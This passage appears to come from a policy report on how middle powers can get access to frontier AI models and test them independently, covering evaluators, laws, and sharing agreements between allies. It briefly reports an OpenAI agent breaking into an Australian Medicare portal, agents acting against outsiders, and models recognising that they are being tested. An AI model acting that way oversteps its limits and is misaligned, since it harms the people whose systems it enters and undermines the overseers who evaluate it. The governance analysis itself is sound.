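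Companies may also stop releasing open models. Plattner warned in May that Chinese companies had stopped publishing updates to some models they used to release openly. If that became widespread, a government would be left with older models that fell further behind the newest ones. Open models are still the best place for a new institute to start, because it can use them to build up its staff and equipment while it negotiates for access to closed ones.

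### Asking another partner

A country that loses one partner's help might turn to another. Britain has an agreement on AI security with Australia, and the UK government says UK AISI shares best practice with research bodies across the major economies. Such links are useful for sharing methods and for getting access to models that one partner has and another lacks.

If no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, Britain could not get a second-hand account of it from Canberra, Brussels or Tokyo. For a closed American model, the allies' many possible sources all depend on the same developer and the same government. Even in April, when access was less political, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received the first Mythos for safety testing.

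Europe got access later than Britain for the same reason. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still lacked Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. UK AISI could already have found out in July anything that ENISA could have told Britain.

The remaining option is to ask the Americans for their findings instead of the model. The classified benchmark should produce the kind of result an ally wants, and the Five Eyes agencies have long had channels for sharing secrets. The June order neither requires nor forbids sharing the findings. A secret finding could help a cyber agency decide what to warn about, but the agency could not show it to a hospital or a water company, and outside experts could not check it. British reports are attractive partly because anyone can read them. The American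 think tank CEPA observes that governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

Asking another partner therefore works best when the refusal doesn't apply to every partner. If a developer has no time for Germany but has already given its model to Britain, Germany can ask the British, but it has no one else to ask if Washington withholds a model from everyone.

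### Hosting models at home

Bradshaw proposed hosting frontier models in Australia to reduce the country's dependence, and she called access to them "a matter of urgency". Other officials wanted companies to train models there as well, partly to give the government influence and partly to bring Australian specialists home. Bradshaw also suggested that the government could compel companies to give it early access, which would need new legal powers.

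Hosting a copy would keep the model available if the connection were lost, but it is much less certain to help if permission to use the model were withdrawn. The June directive restricted access by nationality, including for Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. An American company running its model in a Canberra data centre might have to obey a similar order. To be safe from such an order, Australia would need its own staff to control the machines and hold the model's weights, which a developer would be reluctant to allow because thieves would target the weights.

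Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. By that estimate, decisions made abroad could affect all but about a fortieth of the capacity in Britain.

Australia also faces domestic obstacles. Jenna Priestley of the Australian attorney-general's department told the inquiry that copyright law was the developers' "key concern" about training models in the country. OpenAI made the same point in its submission, though it has a commercial interest in looser rules. Copyright is less of an obstacle to hosting a model already trained elsewhere, so Australia could pursue hosting first.

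The more ambitious course is to build a frontier model at home. In its action plan of 7 July, the European Commission called for sovereign frontier capabilities and warned of dependence on systems that "others can suddenly switch off". Sevenard and Cook share this concern but doubt that Europe can act on it, because it lacks cheap electricity, capital and well-paid specialists. They are too quick to blame regulation and green politics, but the shortages are real. The British government has set aside £1.6 billion for domestic AI firms and hardware. Even if such programmes succeed, studying a European model would not reveal what an American one can do.

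A hosted copy of a foreign model would be more useful for evaluation than a weaker domestic model, but only while the copy was current. If open models continue to catch up in four to seven months, a copy without updates would, after that time, be no better at cyber tasks than a model anyone can download. Hosting can protect a country from a sudden cut-off, but the country would still depend on the developer for updates.

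## What does an independent national evaluator need?

A government with access to a model still needs people who can test it, a safe place to run the tests, and officials who will act on the results. UK AISI is the best-documented public body that has all of these, and its accounts show roughly what they cost.

### What UK AISI has

The institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, according to the annual report of its parent, the British science department (DSIT, 2026). The department's research budget allocates it £240 million over the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. AISI gives a slightly higher figure of £66 million a year. In October the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the money. If it covers the same four years, the annual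 budget will be about £90 million.

The institute costs £66 million a year, or up to £660,000 for each of its 100 specialists. That covers much more than the specialists' salaries, including policy staff and some of its £15 million in research grants. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing, while most new evaluators would have to find computing elsewhere.

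An evaluator needs specialists in getting the most out of a model, specialists in building a realistic network for it to attack, and specialists in judging whether its answer on a virus would really help someone make a weapon. UK AISI's senior scientists came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top people despite paying less than the private sector. A country without a large AI industry nearby may find this harder. The Decoder reports that the industry association Bitkom wants the German institute to offer salaries outside the normal public pay scales. An institute that hires from developers also needs rules on who may assess a former employer's model.

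An evaluator's computing needs depend on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model normally runs on its developer's machines, so the evaluator pays for tokens and needs few chips of its own. But the developer may then be able to see the test questions, so the two sides have to agree on what the developer may record. An open-weight model runs on the evaluator's own chips, which costs more at the start but keeps the questions private. In both cases the evaluator needs an isolated network, so that an agent told to attack a simulated company can't reach a real one. Long tests also cost more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A newcomer with little money would therefore do better to run a few long tests than many short ones.

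Test software is the cheapest thing an evaluator needs, because UK AISI gives its Inspect platform away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it. Test tasks are expensive because the evaluator has to build them, keep them secret and replace them when models solve them, as UK AISI must now do with Zero Energy.

The institute relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to closed models, according to CEPA. A useful agreement covers both the public version of a model and a version without safeguards. It also specifies how long the testers have, whether they hear about updates, and who decides what they may publish.

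Developers that give UK AISI a model get free expert testing in return. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were closed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The CEPA writer held a policy fellowship funded by Google, one of the four companies, but the incentive she describes is real. The drawback is that the institute becomes an adviser to the companies it assesses, and it may find it awkward to criticise in public a decision it helped to make.

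UK AISI has unusually close links to the rest of government, including the prime minister. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In late 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. He asked it to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

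Britain is also paying for people to act on what the testers find. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre that will look for weaknesses across the country, and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The combined £110 million is nearly as much as the new money for UK AISI.

The institute can't compel anyone to give it a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the government's. The lack of guaranteed access became clear in September, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers. A British law on access would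 not have removed an American order, but it would have made it harder for a company to refuse on its own initiative.

### Other countries' designs

The table compares UK AISI with six other bodies. The resource figures for Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU come from 2024 and 2025 announcements and may have changed since.

| Body | Main task | Resources | Who got advanced closed models in 2026 | Published model tests |
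|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and advises government | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year before October's increase | The institute itself, with an interruption in September | Many, including Mythos Preview and the Astra models |
| German AI Security Institute | To analyse models and their effect on German cyber security | Unknown | Nobody by May, later unknown | None known |
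| Australian AI Safety Institute | Studies AI risks, and would assess models under the planned law | A$29.9 million to set it up | The Australian Signals Directorate | Joint exercises |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funds and carries out research on AI risks | C$50 million over five years | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Joint exercises |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Writes testing guidance and coordinates ministries | About 30 staff | Unknown | Joint exercises |
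| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Research and evaluation within a state research institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch | The Korea Internet and Security Agency | Joint exercises |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | More than 125 staff, many of them lawyers and policy specialists | ENISA | Joint exercises |

In Australia, Canada, South Korea and the EU, the models are known to have gone to a cyber or intelligence agency rather than the body set up to study AI. This made sense for finding flaws in national software, but an agency that uses Mythos to search its own systems learns mainly about those systems. It doesn't necessarily measure how the model compares with its predecessors or how easily someone could get round its safeguards. Canada could probably learn more about the model at little cost by letting its safety institute work with the copy its cyber centre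 already has, if Anthropic's terms allow that.

The institutes also differ in what their governments want from them. Canada's spends much of its money on academic research, which builds expertise but takes too long to help in the week a model appears. Japan's has concentrated on guides for companies that test their own systems, and in October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on evaluation methods. Germany's mandate is much closer to Britain's. The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, wants the German institute to analyse models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards. The institute therefore has political backing from the start. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, lists such backing among the reasons for the British institute's success, along with funding, talent and freedom to operate. The Decoder's report on the decision doesn't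 give a budget or staff numbers, so it is not yet clear whether the German institute will have the funding, talent and freedom it needs.

### The EU's power to demand a model

Unlike UK AISI, the EU AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, in two situations set out in Article 92 of the AI Act. The European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

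Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has requested from the developer are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risk by sending the Office a formal alert.

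The Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine in its request. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can also demand safeguards, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

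This power is strong on paper but a poor substitute for Britain's early access. It is for investigating a particular doubt, whereas UK AISI tests models routinely. Article 92 does not mention a version with the safeguards switched off, and a developer could dispute whether the Commission may ask for one. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have had no right to demand access to it.

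The Commission is not known to have completed an evaluation under Article 92. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 a month after the Commission's power under that article came into force, but it got access to the model through talks that had started long before. The power may still have helped, since a company negotiating with Brussels knows what could follow a refusal, but nobody outside those talks can tell how much.

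### Australia's plan after the Medicare breach

Australia wants a similar power because an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. The government then commissioned a Rapid Review from its own agencies, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a law on frontier AI.

The law firm Piper Alderman summarises the plan in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards. They would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models and rapidly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute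 would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The review recommends considering time-bound reports of both cyber incidents and *misaligned behaviour*, when a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. It also suggests that a company could commit a crime by failing to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The government was still writing the legislation in November (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Outsiders can't check the evidence behind the recommendations because the government has not published the full review, a decision Albanese attributed to national security.

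The government has not yet drafted most of the rules the law needs to work. It has not said which companies count as frontier AI companies, what an evaluation involves, which incidents a company must report and how quickly, how large the penalties are, or when the duties start. It has also not decided whether a company's incident report can be used as evidence against it. Companies will report near misses more readily if their reports can't be used against them, but a protection that is too broad would let them escape punishment for violations by reporting them first.

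The law's definition of which models it covers matters most. A law that covered only released models would not have applied to the Medicare incident, which involved an internal model. The announcement places the duties on companies and mentions every stage of development, which suggests that ministers want to include internal models. If the law does include them, Australia will be asking developers for more than the EU can, and they will resist harder.

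The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provides for people to do the testing. The A$29.9 million for setting up the institute is roughly a quarter of what UK AISI spends in a year. Even if Parliament gave the institute a right to examine every frontier model, it might have the staff and money to examine very few.

Britain may also move towards compulsory oversight. The parliamentary committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or ban a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. UK AISI would supply the evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the decision. Separating testing from enforcement is sensible because companies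 will speak less openly to testers who can also fine them.

The government chose a quicker route in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The amendment would apply to developers whose models are used by an essential service, such as an energy company. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers, a fair complaint whatever one thinks of the aim.

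### Does market access give a smaller state enough leverage?

These laws all rely on the threat that a company will be fined or lose customers if it refuses to cooperate. The threat is weaker when it comes from a small country than from the EU. For example, a hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion, including $8 billion from the EU and $400 million from a smaller country. Either could fine it 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion.

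| | EU | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's annual revenue there | $8 billion | $400 million |
| Maximum fine | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Time to earn the fine back in that market | About 8 weeks | 3 years |

The developer would rather pay the EU's fine than leave. It might well leave the smaller country, and the real period would be longer than three years because not all revenue is profit. A small state that copies the EU's formula therefore has a penalty it can hardly use. A penalty can also be too small to influence a frontier developer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, caps administrative fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

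A ban is an even less convincing threat, because the country's own companies and network defenders would lose the model too.

The leverage a state needs depends on what it asks for. Reporting an incident takes a developer little effort, so even a modest market should be enough to secure incident reports. Testing the public version before release is a bigger request, mainly because it takes staff time and may delay the release. A version without safeguards is the hardest to get, since a leak could damage the company everywhere. A state with 1% of the market can probably insist on incident reports but will have to persuade companies to agree to the other two.

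The limited evidence on whether regulation drives developers away is fairly reassuring. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law to explain its 7%, and the EU figure is only four points higher despite the AI Act. The figures don't show what would happen if a state demanded a model without safeguards.

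Some states can offer AI companies more than customers. Australia has land and renewable energy for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large one near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A company can't move a data centre abroad once it is built, so it has a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the government. Governments can also come to depend on the companies. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory is receiving up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but a government that takes such gifts may hesitate to fine the companies that gave them.

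Market leverage fails in the case that worries allies most. A developer that doesn't sell a model in a country has no sales there to lose, and a developer under an American order can't hand the model over, however large the fine. Joining with other states would help with the first problem, since twenty countries with 1% of the market each have as much together as the EU in the example, but it wouldn't help with an American order.

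### The minimum for a country that can't afford full testing

A country that can't afford an institute as large as UK AISI can still afford a small team. If it spent as much per specialist as UK AISI does, a team of twelve would cost up to about £8 million a year. The actual cost could be lower, because the team would fund no research grants and build few test networks, or higher, because it would have to buy its own computing. The team's work falls into three parts.

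Some of the evaluator's staff would read foreign reports closely and question the people who wrote them. They need enough experience of running models to notice when a test gave the model too few tokens or counted a refusal as a failure. They also need an agreed contact at the partner institute who can supply transcripts and settings. Staff exchanges, which the UK government has agreed with Australia, are a good way to train such people. These staff should also run some tests themselves on open models, because someone who has never run an evaluation will miss the ways it can go wrong.

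A larger group would test the country's own systems, which no partner can do for it. Information Age reports that in October outside researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australia took down several government websites to patch them urgently. Smith describes a flaw found that month in PHP, a language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. A government needed to know within hours which of its sites used the language and who could repair them, but it didn't need to find the flaw itself. The group therefore needs an up-to-date inventory of important systems, legal permission to attack copies of them, and a model it can buy. Where the law doesn't let it examine privately owned power or water networks, changing that law may help more than hiring another engineer.

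The rest of the team would run a few decisive checks on models, where a single result can change what the government does. For example, if a partner reports that a model can't complete a certain attack, one success by the national team would refute the report, and the team would need few attempts to get it.

| True success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
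|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

The numbers come from the formula 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the success rate and n the number of independent attempts. The Astra models' successful runs on Zero Energy had median costs of $168 to $429, so 29 attempts at those rates would cost roughly $5,000 to $12,000. Failed runs may cost more, because the model keeps going until it reaches the token limit.

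Checking a more precise claim takes more work. To have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one, the team would need about 42 attempts with each of two models. It could still manage that, but the result rarely changes the advice to patch. A small team should leave such measurements to its partners and look for capabilities they may have missed, especially in the national language or on equipment common in its country.

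If every attempt fails, the result is much less useful. After 29 failed attempts, the team could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 10% under its own test conditions, and a determined attacker would accept a 10% chance of success.

A small country can also buy some of this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's national accreditation service to certify private firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and other governments could hire such firms for a few weeks a year. The firms will often want developers as customers too, so a government should ask who else pays them. It should also keep at least two or three specialists on staff, because officials need expertise to judge a contractor's report, just as they do to judge a partner's.

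The team needs an established way to reach someone who can act. The team could be part of the national cyber agency, which already warns operators and has staff on duty at night. It should know in advance which findings justify waking a minister. Otherwise its warning could go unread, as OpenAI's email to the Australian government did at first.

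## What agreements make reliance on partners dependable?

Even a well-run national team depends on its partner to send findings promptly and with enough detail to check them. Several governments signed agreements on AI safety and security in 2026, but none is known to require a partner to send a particular finding by a particular time.

### What the bilateral agreements promise

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding in May. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), they aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the international network of government AI institutes. The UK government says the two countries' institutes will follow subjects including cyber attacks together. Sharing is only an aim,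 so a government that withheld a finding would not clearly be breaking the agreement.

The Canadian and South Korean safety institutes signed a memorandum in July. They agreed to exchange information on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations" and to consult each other regularly (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026).

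Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. It is the only one of these agreements known to provide a route for secret material. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". These channels could help a great deal with warnings, but intelligence and cyber agencies use them more than civilian AI institutes do, so a finding might reach Canada's cyber centre without reaching its safety institute.

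The rest of the renewal is less firm. The two governments will set up regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In 2024 they had promised measures to make secondments easier, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, and Britain had offered Canada's institute a share of its priority access to research computing. Two years later, staff exchanges were apparently still at the planning stage.

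The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), from March, is a useful comparison because its full text is available. Each side had to name its contacts within 30 days, and together they had to write a workplan within 180 days, but neither deadline applies to findings. The two governments "may" exchange information, but the memorandum does not authorize them to share classified or sensitive material. Each side pays its own costs, the memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

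| Agreement | Deadlines | Duty to share | Access to raw results | If relations worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia, May | None mentioned | An aim only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Canada–South Korea, July | None mentioned | A general promise to exchange information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK–Canada, October | None mentioned | A general promise, with a route for secrets | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
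| Australia–Canada, March | 30 days for contacts, 180 for a workplan | None | Not mentioned | Six months' notice to end it |

The first three rows are based on official summaries, so the full agreements may contain more. The South Korean announcement describes information exchange in the same words as the Australian text, which suggests Canada used a template. If so, the Korean memorandum probably excludes secret findings too.

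A partner with no duty to share findings can stop sending them at any time without withdrawing from the memorandum. A requirement to give six months' notice of withdrawal therefore protects an ally less than it seems to.

Allies also need to know what a partner has not tested. UK AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for about a week before the Financial Times reported the fact. An ally that heard nothing from the institute in that time could have concluded that the model was harmless, that the institute hadn't tested it, or that it was withholding the results. An agreement could require each institute to tell its partners, in confidence, which important models it has been unable to test. This would take almost no effort, and it would still work when an institute loses access through no fault of its own.

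### The international network

The widest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments agreed to create it at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and it began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany has no seat of its own, and India and Taiwan, which both had to respond to Mythos, are not members.

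The network changed its name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety" and lists measurement first. As coordinator, Britain can help shape the work but can't make commitments for the other members. The American institute, CAISI, wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST.

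In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a manual for testers outside the AI companies. Among other advice, it tells testers to adjust their prompts on one set of questions, as a rule of thumb 70–80% of the total, and to report results only from questions they have not looked at. Testers who adjust their prompts and report results on the same questions will overrate the model, and the manual calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

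The manual covers only automatically scored tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out in-depth treatment of agents, attempts to bypass safeguards, studies of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most of what worried governments in 2026 falls into these areas, including the simulated network attacks and the agents that acted against outsiders. The members plan to address agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

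The network publishes methods, runs joint exercises and holds meetings, but it is not a crisis alert system. Its members have announced no duty to warn one another, no duty officers and no deadlines. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British foreign affairs institute Chatham House, describes the network as "not designed for political action".

The network's membership would also make it hard to send sensitive warnings to everyone. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information into three groups by how a leak would affect security and developers' trust. Thurnherr recommends that Britain and the United States share standards, test software and definitions of incidents with the whole network, and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and results for models already on the market. They should keep pre-release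 results out of the network, though they might share them with specific trusted allies.

An ally that wants early warning needs the results Thurnherr would exclude. Her reasoning is sound as long as developers give access voluntarily, because a company whose secrets leak from one of ten institutes may stop cooperating with all of them. But it applies much more to full reports than to a short warning that names a vulnerable product and a precaution, because such a warning reveals little about the model.

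### What a shared assessment has to contain

A finding that arrives on time can still be useless if the receiving government can't tell what it means. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian safety institute says evaluators should state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. An ally needs this information in a form it can act on, along with the evaluators' depth of access to the model and an expiry date for the finding.

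| Item | What the partner should send | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and who hosted it | The ally applies an old result to a stronger model |
| Depth of access | Whether safeguards were on, how long testers had, what they took on trust | The ally mistakes a refusal for an inability |
| Methods | Tasks, tools, token budget, number of attempts, how the testers marked them | Nobody can repeat or compare the test |
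| Raw scores | The result of every attempt, with transcripts for trusted partners | Scoring errors stay hidden |
| Uncertainty | A range for each score, and signs that the model recognised the test | The ally treats chance differences as real |
| Omissions | What the testers didn't examine, and what they are withholding | The ally takes silence for reassurance |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that would cancel the finding sooner | An outdated finding goes on guiding policy |

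Raw results are the most contentious item. The Canadian institute would withhold questions about weapons, successful attack methods and any test questions that developers might train on. It would still let evaluators send jailbreak methods securely to trusted bodies, including network members. Thurnherr is more cautious because attackers can use a leaked method for bringing out a dangerous ability. A reasonable compromise would be to send full transcripts only to institutes that will rerun the test, and to tell everyone else how the partner built and checked it.

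Allies could borrow a scale from company audits to specify depth of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence to place in an audit. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

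The scale fits government testing only loosely, since it rates audits of whole companies. UK AISI had privileged access to the Astra models when it tested them without safeguards, but the published results cover little else about OpenAI, so level 1 is probably the closest match. An ally that saw "level 1" on a report would know that the report didn't cover models the company uses only internally, such as the one that got into the Australian Medicare portal. The partner would still have to list what its testers could and couldn't do, because two level 1 tests can differ a lot.

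Brundage and colleagues also explain why findings should have an expiry date: a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them fails. A new version of the model, a change to its safeguards or a leak of its weights should each cancel the finding of a model test.

The partner also needs a final expiry date for the judgement, in case none of those events happens or nobody notices. Suppose two countries agree that a judgement about the cyber threat is out of date once the length of tasks that leading models can complete has grown by half. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by half in 4.7 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.7 months, so the judgement should expire after roughly 12 weeks. The test score remains true of the version tested, but it becomes a less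 reliable guide to what attackers can do.

### Recognition, pooling and replication

Under the present agreements, a government still has to judge each foreign finding for itself. Several stronger designs would reduce that work.

Mutual recognition already exists for IT security products such as firewalls and smart cards. The arrangement dates from 1998, now covers about thirty countries, and uses an international testing standard called the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory tests a product, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members accept it. The national bodies inspect one another regularly. Some members only accept certificates and never issue any, so a country can take part without a laboratory.

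Until 2014, the members accepted certificates for the first four of seven levels of testing. They now accept only the first two, unless the test follows detailed requirements that several countries have written together for that type of product. They wanted results from different countries to be comparable, and found that easier to guarantee for simple or closely specified tests. Some European countries kept a separate agreement to recognise deeper tests among themselves.

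AI testing could follow the same pattern. Allies might soon recognise each other's results on a fixed set of tests run on a model's public version. They are much further from recognising a judgement that a model without safeguards is too weak to attack a power company, because they have no common specification for such a test. Britain and Canada took a small step in October by agreeing to develop standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices.

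Speed is the bigger obstacle. A Common Criteria certificate often takes many months, and manufacturers accept the wait because they want to sell to governments. An AI developer could release several models in that time. Recognition therefore works better for safeguards and company procedures, which change more slowly, than for warnings about new models.

A pooled evaluator would save more money. If ten countries equally funded an institute with UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million, each would pay £6.6 million, less than the upper estimate for a national team of twelve. Officials and advisers discussed a related idea in June 2026 at the British High Commission in Ottawa. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, participants wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. The meeting's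 rules kept most speakers anonymous. One adviser complained that Prime Minister Carney's call for middle powers to cooperate had led to little meaningful follow-up. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the country could lead one.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more ambitious arrangement, an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of institutes. The agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and monitor whether countries enforce common safeguards, later with inspections of data centres. To make countries join, he would let only those with a certified regulatory system import the most advanced chips.

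The chips would give such an agency real power, but mainly through the United States and the few other countries that dominate their supply. Middle powers could not create that incentive without Washington. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and he accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if it didn't. He expects the path to take years or decades, which is too long for an ally to wait.

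A European evaluator would be easier to set up because the EU AI Office already has staff and legal powers. But Zelikow and colleagues want threat evaluators to stay at arm's length from regulators, so a pooled European institute should be separate from the AI Office, even if the two share computers and test software.

Pooling also exposes every member to the same mistakes, because they all fund and rely on a single evaluator. Thurnherr calls this danger a research "monoculture" and considers some duplication important in a young field.

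Allies could instead divide the testing by subject, as they did in the July 2025 joint exercise on leaks, fraud and cyber attacks. One country might test cyber skills, another biology and another how models behave in different languages. Each would become expert in its own subject, but if one lost access to a model, the allies would have no assessment of that model in that subject. For each subject, a second country should therefore keep enough skill to take over the testing.

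Partners could deal with the shared mistakes by taking turns repeating some of an institute's tests, which would take a fraction of the work of repeating them all. Suppose an institute issues 12 reports a year, and three partners take turns repeating the test behind one report in four, chosen at random. Each partner would repeat only one test a year. If a repeat has an 80% chance of exposing an error that runs through all the reports, there is a 20% chance of finding the error with each report issued. The partners would then have a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of finding it within six reports and a 93% chance within twelve.

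This method finds recurring errors, such as those caused by a faulty scoring program. It will miss a one-off mistake in any report whose tests nobody repeats. The partners also need access to the same model, so the method would work best for open-weight models and for closed models sold to the public.

### Who gets to join

Zelikow and colleagues propose cooperation in groups of different sizes. A small coalition, built on the British and American AI institutes, would do the most dangerous work, testing what hostile states could do with AI and developing countermeasures. Its members would have to be "ready, willing, and able". A larger group would bring together the countries that supply chips and equipment, and a wider community of AI institutes, possibly including China, would discuss common safety problems. The results of the secret work would reach the larger groups as guidance and standards.

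This design accounts for secrecy and lets governments cooperate with rivals on some questions without showing them everything. Its weakness for allies is that the United States holds the central position. The proposal itself compares AI with the sharing of nuclear secrets, where close cooperation between Britain and the United States broke down after the Second World War. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own bomb in 1952. Having something of its own to offer probably helped Britain regain access. An AI partner that only receives findings would have less to bargain with.

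Chatham House argues that middle powers can align with the United States or China, or coordinate with each other, but that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It wants to strengthen the existing network so that members can share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams. It also suggests groups in which governments and companies exchange warnings, and emergency backchannels in countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or Britain. Its evidence comes from earlier cyber crises, including the 2017 attack that disrupted hospitals across England, in which governments needed technical authority, trusted information and private lines of contact.

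Backchannels and response teams are cheap compared with a new institute, and they would be useful even if the United States did not take part. But they can only pass on information that a member already has.

Classification can also stop a warning, because a government that receives a secret finding usually needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Intelligence agencies write a second, less sensitive version that the recipient may circulate, and AI institutes could do the same. UK AISI's contracts with developers would also have to allow such warnings. Otherwise the institute might need a company's permission to send one during an emergency.

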